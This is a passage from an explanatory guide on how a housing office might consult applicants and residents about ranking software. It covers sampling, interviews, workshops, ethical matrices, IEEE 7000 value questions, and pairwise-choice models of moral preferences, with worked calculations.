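Some of the largest errors concerned the people a housing office needs to hear from. The volunteer samples overstated the share of adults who received food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had worked in the past week by 12. Pew Research Center also found large errors for Hispanic adults and people under 30, although companies promote these samples as a cheap way to reach small groups. The check covered mostly facts about people's lives, so errors in measuring their opinions could be larger or smaller. Panel companies now also have to catch answers written by language models. Random panels are biased too. They overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who join panels also tend to vote.

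Sortition suits questions about how to handle a problem because it yields a mixed group small enough to meet. Most people decline, so organisers must invite far more than they need. For a German citizens' assembly with 160 members, Bürgerrat's *How sortition works* assumes that 3% will accept, which means drawing about 5,333 addresses (160 ÷ 0.03). Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 letters, a fifth of them to the poorest postcodes, to fill 110 places, according to The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality*. A computer then drew a balanced group from the people who were free on the dates.

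Balancing means that volunteers don't all have the same chance of being chosen. Suppose 80 volunteers have a degree and 20 don't, and the organisers want 20 of each. Everyone without a degree gets a seat, but only a quarter of the graduates do. Balancing also can't correct for traits nobody measured. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues note in *Fair Enough?* that members of such assemblies tend to be more engaged with politics than the average person. In a large Austrian experiment, reported in *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) found that participants also differed from the population in how much control they believe they have over what happens to them. An applicant who thinks nothing she tells the office will matter has little reason to answer its letter, whatever her age or income.

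The office must also decide which list to draw from. If one adult in twenty in the invented city is waiting for a flat, a lottery among all adults will put about two applicants on a panel of 40. Those two would have to explain the waiting list to 38 people who are not on it. Drawing half the panel from the waiting list would solve this, but the panel would no longer represent the city's adults as a whole.

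### How many people to ask

Suppose that 5% of the waiting households, or 300 of the 6,000, share a concern, such as the fear that the records hide a partner's violence. If the office picks households at random, each one has a 95% chance of not sharing it. The chance that a whole set of interviews includes nobody who does is:

20 interviews: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

60 interviews: 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

So 20 random interviews would miss the concern more than a third of the time, and 60 would miss it about one time in twenty. If only 1% of households held it, 60 interviews would still miss it more than half the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). The real chance of missing it is higher, because not everyone who has the concern will mention it to an interviewer.

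Measuring how many people hold a view takes a larger sample. The usual measure of precision is the *margin of error*, the distance either side of a survey's result within which the true figure should lie in 95 surveys out of 100. For a result near 50%, where the margin is widest, it equals 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), where n is the number of respondents. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen adults in the invented city answer a survey, and 50 of them are waiting for a flat:

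All 1,000: 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 points

The 50 applicants: 1.96 × √(0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.139, or about 14 points

If 60% of those 50 applicants want illness to count for more than waiting time, the true share among all applicants could be from about 46% to 74%. The survey would be nearly useless for learning what the people the software ranks think, even though it would measure opinion across the city precisely. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American association of opinion researchers, puts the margin for 200 people at 6.9 points. The office could reach that by drawing another 150 names from the waiting list. It would then need to give each applicant's answer less weight when reporting results for the whole city.

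Neither calculation works for a purposive sample, because both assume that respondents were chosen at random. AAPOR limits the margin of error to surveys in which everyone had a known chance of selection. If the office finds its 20 interviewees through a women's refuge, nearly all of them may fear a violent partner, while perhaps none will if it finds them through employers, so the 0.95 in the formula doesn't apply to either group. A purposive sample can therefore turn up a rare concern much faster than a random one, but the number of people who mention it doesn't show how common it is.

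Since 2015 the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has allowed pollsters to publish a figure for precision even when the sample was not chosen at random. They must describe the statistical model behind the figure and how they tested its assumptions (AAPOR, 2016), and there is no such model for 20 hand-picked interviews. Interviewers often stop instead at *saturation*, when new interviews bring up nothing new, as Ajmani and colleagues did after twelve. This rule is sensible, but saturation only shows that the kinds of people already interviewed have no more to add.

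### Making it possible to take part

In an earlier white paper, Partnership on AI treats all participation as labour that organisers should recognise. The homelessness study paid $60 for a session that averaged 108 minutes, about $33 an hour, on the advice of county staff who had recruited homeless people before. The housing office should check how a payment affects benefits before offering one, since some applicants could lose as much as they gain.

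Money doesn't remove every obstacle. Partnership on AI also lists childcare, fares, spoken and sign language interpreters, braille, wheelchair-accessible rooms, and the cost of an internet connection. In the homelessness study, the researchers explained the software with comic strips because many homeless people have trouble reading, and let participants choose between meeting in person and online. These arrangements affect who ends up in the sample. If one in ten households on the waiting list can't read the invitation, the lottery covers only nine-tenths of the list, even if a computer draws the names at random.

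An applicant may also fear that she will lose her chance of a flat if she criticises the office, and that fear will change what she says even if it is unfounded. The homelessness researchers told participants that they worked independently of the county, and met each of them alone. They discussed a fictional applicant, so nobody had to describe her own life. They also passed on anonymous remarks from the other groups, so a homeless person could respond to county workers without meeting them. The housing office could hire outside interviewers, promise in writing that no answer will enter a case file, and arrange never to learn who took part, which is hard if caseworkers do the recruiting.

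Staff have similar reasons to keep quiet. Partnership on AI warns that employees may withhold criticism to protect their jobs. For Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), a researcher interviewed eight British civil servants and participation specialists, beginning with a hypothetical case so that they could speak more freely. Most described a culture in which officials feared opening their work to public and media scrutiny.

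Some groups have already answered too many questions. One researcher told Kim and colleagues about always working in the wake of whatever the university has done to a community, and said that a charity may have no staff to spare. Park (2025), in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for ‘More Inclusive’ AI*, adds that people may feel they wasted their time if their advice has no effect on the result. Before calling a shelter, the housing office can read what residents have already told other departments and ask only about what is missing. If the shelter still refuses, the office should record the refusal. Many of the projects that Kim and colleagues reviewed gave too little detail about recruitment for outsiders to tell who was missing.

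### People who cannot answer for themselves

The case for using *proxies*, people who answer on behalf of others, is that some interests would otherwise go unheard. A toddler can't say whether overcrowding should count for more than waiting time, an applicant with advanced dementia may not follow the question, and nobody knows who will apply in 2035. A proxy such as a nurse who has visited hundreds of crowded flats may also know things that no single family does.

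But proxies have interests and opinions of their own. In the homelessness study, a service provider argued that the software could not be fair unless it considered race, because Black people face discrimination every day. Several homeless participants, at least one of them Black, wanted it to ignore race. Either side may be right, but the researchers would not have learned of this disagreement if they had let service providers speak for their clients.

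Organisers may also consult proxies when the affected people could answer for themselves. In the same study, a formerly homeless man noticed that the algorithm seemed to favour people who cause problems for others over people who suffer inwardly, a serious criticism of what it predicts, though a county worker doubted that clients could say anything useful about it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a city's public register of algorithms, consulted municipal staff, the ombudsman and civil society organisations, partly for their understanding of the effects on citizens. That choice is defensible for questions about how to govern a register, but it would be a poor way to learn what it is like to be turned down for a flat.

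Proxies are most reliable on what they have seen. *Listening before Asking* (2026) describes dementia-care research in which advisers with lived experience helped shape the study's assumptions and the interpretation of its results. A daughter who cares for her father can tell the housing office that stairs frighten him. If she adds that he should live near her, that could be his wish or only hers. The office should record such answers under the proxy's name and ask several proxies whose interests differ. It can also test its own officers as proxies by having them predict what ordinary applicants will say and then asking the applicants. If the officers predict badly, they are unlikely to do better for people who can't correct them.

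## Drawing out ethical concerns in interviews and workshops

Even if the housing office consults the right people, it may learn only what it already suspected, because most people answer only the question they are asked. The designers of a nursing home monitor that Pommeranz and colleagues describe knew that residents value privacy, so they let carers and relatives watch a virtual model of the room instead of camera images. But they overlooked the moral burden on relatives, such as a daughter who can now check on her father at any hour. A questionnaire about privacy would probably have missed this burden too, but the daughter might have mentioned it if she had been talking freely about her week.

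### Interviews

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer has a list of topics but follows up whatever the other person raises. For the invented housing office, the list might look like this:

1. When did you last deal with the housing office, and what happened?
2. What does the office not know about how you live?
3. (After a short explanation of the software) Who might end up too low on the list?
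4. Why would that be wrong? Can you think of an example?
5. What should I have asked you?

An applicant who has hidden her partner's violence may mention it when answering the second question, before the interviewer has said anything about software or safety. If the interviewer instead opens by asking whether she worries about privacy, she will probably say yes, and the conversation may not get much further. Each interview takes about an hour. Researchers then mark the passages in the transcript that contain a concern and group similar ones, which usually takes longer than the interview.

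Some people talk more easily when they have something of their own to point at. Pommeranz and colleagues asked six people to spend a week photographing whatever mattered to them at work and at home. Each took at least ten pictures, labelled them, filled in a standard psychological questionnaire about values, and explained the photographs to a researcher. One man had photographed a traffic jam because time alone in his car gave him a chance to relax in a busy working life.

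Most of the values appeared in all three sources, but the interviews gave the most detail about what a value meant in someone's life. The questionnaire also identified values that barely featured in people's own accounts. It scored universalism (concern for all people and for nature) as important to four of the six participants, but only one of them hinted at it in the interview.

These people were describing their working lives, not a piece of software, and the researchers themselves decided which value each remark expressed. The study is therefore weak evidence for ranking the methods, but it is a good reason to give people more than one way to answer. The housing office could ask applicants to photograph whatever the form leaves out about their home. It should not ask this of anyone who would be in danger if someone at home noticed them taking the photographs.

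### Focus groups and workshops

In a focus group, a moderator leads a discussion among a handful of people, and one person's story can remind another of something she would not have mentioned alone. A workshop adds a task, such as writing down ideas or sorting cards. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran seven online workshops about software that American child welfare agencies use to help decide which families to investigate. The software uses government records to estimate the risk to a child. Most of the 35 participants were parents with experience of the child welfare system or people who worked in it.

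In each 90-minute session, the researchers spent 10 minutes explaining how the models work, an hour on three discussion questions and 20 minutes collecting ideas for change. Only the second question mentioned the models. The researchers first asked what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, then asked for the models' pros and cons, and finally asked what the ideal system's workers and interventions would look like.

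With so much room to answer, many participants questioned the purpose of the models as well as their design. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 8 were neutral and 5 agreed. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency then investigated her and removed her child. She said that such a tool does nothing to support families, and making the model more accurate would not resolve her objection. A woman who had worked in the system for 31 years thought that agencies misread their own data, and that six open cases on one family mean the agency failed to help six times.

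Participants suggested using data to judge the agencies, paying money directly to families and improving caseworkers' conditions. Some suggested abolishing the child welfare system. But one official thought the models could reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were on their way.

The survey figures don't show what American families in general think. Thirteen participants came through an organisation that also trains parents as advocates, and few had been in foster care. The researchers, who argue against current models, chose which themes to report. But they probably did not talk anyone into opposition, since nearly identical surveys before and after the workshops showed no significant change. Stapleton and colleagues contrast their work with an earlier project in which researchers partnered with an agency and asked about scenarios tied to particular design choices. Participants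 in that project also had concerns about the system as a whole, but expressed them less pointedly. The difference may be because Stapleton and colleagues asked open questions and worked independently of the agency, though the two projects also had different participants.

The housing office has not yet decided whether to rank applicants by software at all, so it could begin its workshops by asking what a good way of letting flats would look like. It should also find out what information people hide. Some participants in the child welfare workshops liked the idea of using predictions to direct help to families, but the woman with 31 years' experience warned that "people can't ask for help without a report". An applicant who fears that housing records will reach child welfare may not mention the mould in her children's bedroom, and the software will then rank her too low.

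Group sessions take less time than individual interviews but draw less detail from each person. Seven sessions of 90 minutes took 10.5 hours, while hour-long interviews with the same people would have taken 35. But when five people share an hour of discussion, each gets about 12 minutes. Interviews are better for anything long, private or dangerous to say. The analysis is laborious either way. Stapleton and colleagues attached more than 1,000 labels to passages in their transcripts before grouping the labels into themes.

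### Vignettes and cards

A vignette is a short invented scenario for people to respond to. It helps when the system does not exist yet and, like the fictional applicant in the homelessness study, it spares people from describing their own lives. The housing office could use one like this:

> Mina and her two children sleep in her sister's living room. The city's records show five people in a flat with three bedrooms, so the software places her far down the list. Her sister has asked her to leave by the end of the month.

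An interviewer would then ask what the office should do with Mina's application, and what it would need to know first.

Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, built a workshop around such scenarios at TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research. Their case was an app that estimates the risk of a flare-up for people with COPD, a chronic lung disease, and recommends home care, medication or contacting a doctor. The researchers first held a focus group with a family doctor, a doctor's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients, and turned the dilemmas they heard into three scenarios. In a two-hour workshop, three people then discussed how the app should behave in each scenario, and why.

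The scenarios led participants to debate whether the app should send a smoker to the doctor more often than a non-smoker, even though the non-smoker might also like to see a doctor for company. One participant thought people would hide their smoking if they felt judged. Another pointed out that an app that ignored smoking might relieve the symptoms without addressing the cause. The researchers drew ten values from the discussion, including fairness, patient autonomy and pressure on healthcare. But all three participants worked at TNO, so the trial shows that such a session can be run but is little evidence of what patients would raise.

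Cards help a group to compare many factors without losing track. For a second, two-and-a-half-hour workshop, Ziegfeld and colleagues broke down three of the values into factors such as pain, stress and social support, and made a card for each factor. The participants were a pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also has COPD. They each chose the cards they thought relevant, narrowed them down to three, and then agreed on three as a group.

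The group laid these cards along an arrow in order of importance, with wider gaps where one factor mattered much more than the next. They placed coloured chips on a five-point scale for each factor to mark the acceptable advice at each level. They then discussed combinations and exceptions, such as a pandemic. The results were much closer to rules than an interview transcript is. If any one factor warranted seeing a doctor, the app should recommend it, regardless of the others. The app should not withhold care because of staff shortages.

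### The ethical matrix

An ethical matrix is a table with a row for each group of stakeholders and a column for each principle. It began as a way to assess biotechnology in food production, as Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, recount. To fill it in, a team has to consider every group under every principle, including groups that no interviewee mentioned. The invented housing office's first version might look like this, with the team's own guesses in italics:

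| | Well-being | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting applicants | A woman who hides her partner's violence ranks as safely housed | They cannot correct the records about them | People who are good at forms rank higher |
| Applicants' children | *They change schools when the family moves across the city* | Nobody asks teenagers where they want to live | A child who lives with each parent in turn counts in only one household |
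| People who never applied | *They go on sleeping on friends' sofas* | They stay away because the office shares its records | Their need never enters the ranking |
| Housing officers | They take the blame for mistakes they could not see | They feel unable to overrule the software | *Officers who overrule it often face more checks* |

The office can use the italics to plan its next interviews. Someone who has the notes could probably fill in a table of this size in an afternoon, but checking it with each group takes longer. The table does not weigh the concerns, and one grave harm takes up less space than several small ones. It also has no place for the objection that the office should not use software to rank people at all, so the team should add a line for such objections below the table.

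Tantalaki and colleagues use a survey to fill in their matrices. Their columns are types of bias instead of principles, so that a developer can trace a harm back to a design choice. They used a language model to draft lists of stakeholders and vignettes about biased systems for diagnosing disease and hiring. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students at two European universities each read two vignettes and chose up to two harms per vignette from a fixed list. The language model answered the same questions. Each cell shows the harms named in at least half of the answers, or the most frequent ones if none reached half.

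The harms people expected varied sensibly with the setting. When a diagnostic model was too simple for its task, 80% of respondents expected damage to the patient's health. When developers had tested a hiring model on unbalanced data, 72% expected applicants to lose opportunities. However, each vignette got only about 16 answers. Of eight statistical tests for whether different biases led people to expect different harms, only one gave a clear result.

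The fixed list is a bigger limitation for anyone looking for new concerns, because it can contain only harms its makers already know about. Tantalaki and colleagues also left out harms to society at large, such as deeper inequality, because these are hard to trace to one design decision, so a student who mainly feared such harms had no box to tick. Most of the students were also answering as proxies, since they had to imagine what patients, employers or hospitals would suffer. A matrix of this kind is more useful for sorting harms already found in interviews.

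### Questions from three ethical theories

IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out how to deal with ethical concerns while designing a system. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, explain its value-gathering step. (Spiekermann was vice-chair of the standard.) The project team and a broad group of stakeholder representatives imagine the system in use on a large scale, and answer one question from each of three theories of ethics. The last two columns show how this might go in the invented housing office:

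| Theory | What participants consider | Question for the housing office | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, which judges by consequences | Which values the system would help or harm | If the office ranked people this way for ten years, who would be better off and who worse? | People who can get a doctor's letter quickly would overtake those who can't |
| Virtue ethics, which judges by character | How the system would change people's character over time | What habits might the ranking encourage in applicants and officers? | Officers would stop asking about anything that isn't on the form |
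| Duty ethics, which judges by principles that everyone should follow | Which of their own principles are so important that society should keep them | What should the office never do to an applicant, even to get a better ranking? | Refuse to believe her unless she reports her partner to the police |

If the local culture has a philosophical or spiritual tradition that these theories don't cover, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it. A specialist, the Value Lead, helps organise the answers. The team then draws on law and philosophy to fill gaps, since few people can name every aspect of a value such as privacy. The results go into a value register, which engineers later use to derive requirements.

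The method was tried at a start-up that planned to offer medical consultations by video and refer patients to specialists whom other doctors rated highly. The start-up's business plan contained 12 values, while stakeholder representatives who answered the three questions named 214 possible harms and 253 benefits (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*). This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the 467 answers include many repetitions. Spiekermann and Winkler's 2022 article counts 54 distinct harms and 63 distinct benefits for what appears to be the same start-up, and describes the people who named them as innovation management students.

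Some of the answers were still valuable. The question about consequences produced the most ideas. The most original ones came from the question about character, such as the idea that doctors who rate each other might become greedy or dishonest. Naming and grouping all the answers took several days.

Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, compared the three questions with ordinary product planning. Seventy-one information systems students first planned features for a food courier app, a smart teddy bear or the video consultation service, thinking about technology, competitors and customers' needs. After six hours of teaching on the ethical theories, they used the three questions to reconsider the same product and came up with more than three times as many ideas that involved a value.

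Bednar and Spiekermann did not count an idea again if the student had already had it, which put the ethical questions at a disadvantage. But the students also had three prompts to work through, had just spent six hours on ethics, and had to name the value behind each idea. People would naturally find more values when told to look for them from several angles. The questions are still worth borrowing, because they take little effort to ask and the one about character covers ground that other methods tend to miss. No one has tested whether they would help tenants and applicants as much as they help students.

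### Where sessions go wrong

Everyone in a workshop may agree that the ranking should be fair, but the office learns little from this, just as New Haven's officials learned little from their show of hands. People often find it hard to be more precise about values. Participants in the photograph study talked easily about what mattered to them at work but had trouble linking it to a value, and four of the six found the questionnaire difficult. At TNO, participants gave personal examples, and the facilitator restated these as values and checked the wording with them. Interviewers can also ask for examples first and name the values later. They need to ask directly about conflicts too, because few people in the photograph study mentioned a trade-off unprompted. People who agree on fairness may well disagree about whether a family that turned down a flat should keep its place on the list.

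A list of values can also suggest a concern to the people who read it. In Vienna, students analysed a system for tracking customers' location in a fashion shop that wanted to attract older people. One group had read a list of ethical principles that included privacy, and named privacy as the main problem. Another group had not read the list, but visited the shop and talked to elderly customers, who cared most about getting help on the spot and less about privacy if they got help in return for sharing their location. Spiekermann and Winkler present this as a warning about lists, but the visit may explain the difference just as well.

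If participants keep using the words on the handout, it may have prompted their answers. It is safer to begin with open questions and show the list at the end, to remind people of anything they forgot. TNO's participants said that their list sometimes helped. The organisers should also note which concerns came up before anyone saw the list. Participants can also influence one another. Stapleton and colleagues left each group's comments in a shared document for later groups to read and answer. This let people build on earlier ideas, but a point that recurs across the workshops may have come from one person.

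Deference is harder to detect because it looks like agreement. An officer whose manager is listening may call the software helpful, and an applicant may drop a complaint once an engineer tells her that the data are fine. The office can ask a few participants the same questions again in private and see whether their answers change. In their 2020 article, Spiekermann and Winkler warn that hierarchies and hidden agendas can stifle criticism, and recommend encouraging everyone to question any claim. Such encouragement does little for an officer who fears for her job, so a separate session is a better remedy. Stapleton and colleagues held two of their workshops for parents only, and leaders of a parents' organisation helped to run them. It seems likely that parents spoke more freely there, though the researchers did not measure this.

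Separate sessions don't remove distrust of the organisers. One participant in the child welfare workshops speculated that the inventors of the models were behind the study and wanted to prepare for critics' objections, although the researchers had said they worked independently. A participant who believes this has good reason to withhold her best arguments.

Dominant speakers are easy to spot in a transcript, for instance when one person in a group of five produces half the words. At TNO, participants wrote down their thoughts alone for five minutes before each of them spoke, and in the card workshop they chose cards individually before the group decided. Participants in the first workshop reported that everyone had had a fair chance to speak. With three colleagues in the group, this was an easy test of the method, but the writing takes only five minutes, so the housing office should use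 it too.

Participants who don't understand the software may object to things it doesn't do, or may raise no objection because they can't picture it. A short explanation can be enough. Only two participants in the child welfare workshops had much technical knowledge of the models, but after a ten-minute explanation with two diagrams, participants suggested that developers leave out postcodes and add data about caseworkers. But some of the students in the survey by Tantalaki and colleagues, even after their one-hour lecture, chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence. The researchers suggest adding comprehension checks. In an interview, the simplest check is to ask the applicant to explain the software in her own words.

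The organisers' ignorance of daily life can do as much damage, and they are unlikely to notice it on their own. Ziegfeld and colleagues took the factors on their cards from the research literature and included pain. The pharmacist, the nurse and the doctor explained that pain matters less in COPD than shortness of breath, which had no card. They wrote shortness of breath on a blank card and put it among their top three.

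If nobody corrects the organisers during a session, the organisers may not have given participants a chance to do so. The housing office can include blank cards and ask a few applicants to read the vignettes before anyone uses them. It can also have the people who write its questions spend a morning talking to applicants in the waiting room.

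## Measuring preferences by asking people to choose between options

The housing office may learn from a morning in the waiting room that applicants care about children, waiting time and disability, but it won't learn whether a family with two children should come before a disabled man who has waited four years longer. To decide that, the software needs a weight for each factor, which few people can supply. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a donated kidney. Many of them liked the idea of giving each factor a weight, but they could say only which factors mattered more, not how much more. Researchers can instead work out the weights from people's choices between pairs of cases.

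### Ways of asking

The office could put the question to residents in four ways:

| Method | What a resident does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores the importance of waiting time from 0 to 10 | The office wants a quick check of which factors matter at all |
| Ranking | Puts five factors in order | The list is short and the order is enough |
| Pairwise comparison | Sees two applicants and chooses who should get the flat | The office needs to know how much of one factor makes up for another |
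| Conjoint survey | Chooses between applicants whose features a computer has combined at random | The office wants to estimate the effect of many factors across a large group |

A resident who gives every factor a 9 tells the office very little. Ranking the factors prevents such ties, but it doesn't show whether children come first by a wide or narrow margin. Comparisons do show this, but they require many more questions. The office should choose its method before it sees any results, because scores and choices can favor different options, as they did for the gamblers in Las Vegas.

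A conjoint survey combines features at random in each profile, so researchers can estimate the effect of one feature by comparing how often profiles with and without it are chosen. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes such a survey about immigrants and notes that people's choices may reveal a preference for men that they would not admit to. This makes the method good at detecting prejudice. If residents favoured applicants with local-sounding names, the office should treat that as evidence of prejudice and not add a weight for names to the software.

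When there are only a few possible profiles, people can compare all of them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman et al., 2020) described kidney patients by three features with two values each, such as one alcoholic drink a month or five a day. This gives eight profiles and 28 pairs, and every participant judged every pair. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini et al., 2025) used the answers of 289 people to rank the profiles by how many of the other seven each one beat. Participants generally put age before drinking habits, but they might still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

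Counting wins soon becomes impractical. Five features with four values each give 1,024 profiles and 523,776 pairs. To predict the answers for pairs nobody has judged, researchers need a model of how people choose.

### From choices to weights

The usual model is the logistic model, also called the Bradley-Terry model after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. In the version with features, each applicant's score is the sum of their features, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose the weights in the invented city are 0.6 for each child, 0.2 for each year of waiting and 1.0 for a disability need. Applicant A has two children and has waited one year. Applicant B has no children, has waited five years and has a disability need.

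Score of A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 1.0 × 0 = 1.4

Score of B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 1.0 × 1 = 2.0

If people always chose the higher score, B would win every time. Real people waver, so the model adds a random amount to each score whenever someone looks at the pair. Researchers commonly assume that these amounts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, as McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, do. The assumption is partly a convenience, because the difference between two such amounts follows the logistic curve, which has a simple formula. If d is A's score minus B's, then:

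P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

P(choose B) = e⁻ᵈ / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds of choosing A, which equal eᵈ. Taking the natural logarithm leaves d itself. The log-odds of choosing A are therefore the weighted sum of the differences between the two applicants:

ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = 0.6 × (2 − 0) + 0.2 × (1 − 5) + 1.0 × (0 − 1) = −0.6

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e⁰·⁶) ≈ 0.35

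So people choose A about 35% of the time. In practice the office would work backward from several hundred real choices, using logistic regression to find the weights that make those choices most probable.

The ratios between the weights are useful because they show the trade-offs people make. One child counts for as much as three years of waiting (0.6 ÷ 0.2), and a disability need counts for as much as five. If A had waited four years instead of one, the two scores would be equal and the model would predict an even split. The overall size of the weights shows how consistently people choose. If every weight doubled, the trade-offs would stay the same, but the model would predict that people choose A only 23% of the time.

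The figure of 35% could mean that every resident wavers and chooses A about a third of the time, or that 35% of residents always choose A and the rest always choose B. A survey that asks each question once can't distinguish these cases. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticises earlier work for pooling everyone's answers into one set of scores although the participants differed greatly. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), models fitted to one person predicted choices better than models fitted to a group. Someone then has to combine the individual models. WeBuildAI, a project on distributing donated food, did this by having them vote.

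### How often people change their answers

Researchers have to repeat a question to find out how much a person's answers to it vary. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did so up to ten times over two weeks in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and in each session asked them to decide who should get a kidney in 60 pairs of invented patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients switched between left and right and their features reordered so that participants were less likely to recognise the pairs.

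When one patient had a clear advantage, over 99% of answers favoured that patient, and participants almost never changed their answers. They changed them more often on pairs that divided the group. The abstract gives the rate of change for these pairs as 10–18%, but the figures for the individual pairs range from about 10% to 14%. In the larger study, only 5 people gave perfectly consistent answers to all six pairs.

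Carelessness does not seem to explain this. Participants took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. In the larger study, a pop-up window asked them to confirm each decision, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Participants switched between two patients more often when the logistic model, fitted to each person's own choices, gave the patients closer scores.

These studies were small and lost many participants. The results cover the 19 and 52 people who answered at least half of the questions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version, in which 1,410 people took part. The researchers analysed the 404 who completed at least three of the five sessions and passed every attention check. Each patient now had eight features, including the number of children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six pairs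 appeared twice in every session, and the researchers measured *response stability* for each of them:

response stability = times the person gave their most frequent answer ÷ times they saw the question

The paper's formula defines stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match her more frequent choice. One sentence in the paper describes it as the share that deviate, but the formula is the one to use. Someone who sees a pair ten times and chooses the same patient eight times has a stability of 0.8, and has changed her answer 20% of the time. On average, participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

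A rate of 20% is worse than it sounds, because nobody can have a stability below 0.5. A person who tossed a fair coin at each of ten showings would give the more frequent answer about 62% of the time on average, and so would appear to change only 38% of her answers. On the least stable pairs, participants were therefore roughly halfway between perfect consistency and answering at random. The true rate among the public may be higher, since the people who dropped out or failed an attention check were probably less careful.

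As in the earlier studies, people's answers were less stable on pairs that were hard for them, meaning that their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. Answers were also less stable among people who considered more features, and slightly less stable among those who took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues also sorted participants by how stable their answers were and by how well the models fitted to their different sessions agreed. Models trained on a person's own choices were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. The unstable group's models also tended to get worse over time.

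Models fitted to few answers can understate how distinctive a person's moral preferences are. Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 74%. This comparison understates the difference because each single-session model was fitted to at most 60 answers, whereas the models of different people used all of their sessions. Even when the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, the session models agreed only about 88% of the time.

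### Noise or a change of mind

People sometimes change their answers by mistake and sometimes because they have thought more about the question. In the kidney interviews, 4 of the 20 participants changed their opinion while explaining it. One had called patients' working hours irrelevant but, when choosing between two patients, began to treat the hours as a sign of how well each would live after the transplant. Averaging this person's early and late answers would give half the weight to a view the person had abandoned.

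In the larger survey, participants who gave steady answers used fewer features as the sessions went on and relied more on the one they cared about most. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better, or they may have tired of reading eight lines about each patient, which would make the earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and need people's reasons too.

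The timing of repeated questions can still help show whether people have changed their minds. The office could show a few pairs twice in the same session and again a month later. If residents contradict themselves 15% of the time within the hour and 15% after a month, there is little sign of lasting change. If the figure rises to 30% after a month, some have probably changed their minds. The order of the answers also helps. Someone who chooses A five times and then B five times has the same stability as someone who alternates, but only the first seems to have reconsidered. The office could then show people their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by. The new answer should count if they can give a reason for it. If they can't choose, the office should record them as undecided.

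Even plain noise distorts a survey. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight well-known conjoint studies and closely reproduced the published results, but found that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random. A simple calculation for the invented city shows what this does. Suppose 70% of residents really think that a disability need should outweigh three extra years of waiting, and every resident gives the wrong answer 15% of the time:

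0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.64

The survey would show 64%, because random mistakes pull any majority towards 50%. If the office asks the question twice, the same resident will give matching answers about 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). From that figure the office can work out the 15% error rate, and then correct the result:

(0.64 − 0.15) / (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 0.70

One repeated question is therefore enough for a rough correction. In 2024 slides about the same research, King also advises anyone planning a conjoint survey to add one question for estimating how reliable the answers are. However, my invented figures are neater than a real city's would be.

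People make more mistakes on hard cases than on easy ones, and some people make far more than others, but the calculation assumes a single error rate. It also treats every changed answer as an error, so it would cancel out real changes of mind.

Boerstler and colleagues advise against basing serious policy decisions on studies that ask people only once. A single session is enough when the answer is obvious, but obvious choices reveal little about how much weight people give each factor. To learn whether a child is worth two years of waiting or four, the office has to ask about close calls. People answer these least consistently, so the office should repeat them in later sessions.

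### What the choices leave out

A choice between two patients doesn't show the reasons behind it. In the kidney interviews, people who cared about time on the waiting list had different reasons. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgency, some took it as a measure of suffering, and others thought that whoever had waited longest deserved to go first. All of them might choose the same patient, and the logistic model would give them similar weights. But if the hospital found a better measure of urgency, only the first group would be happy to use it instead of waiting time.

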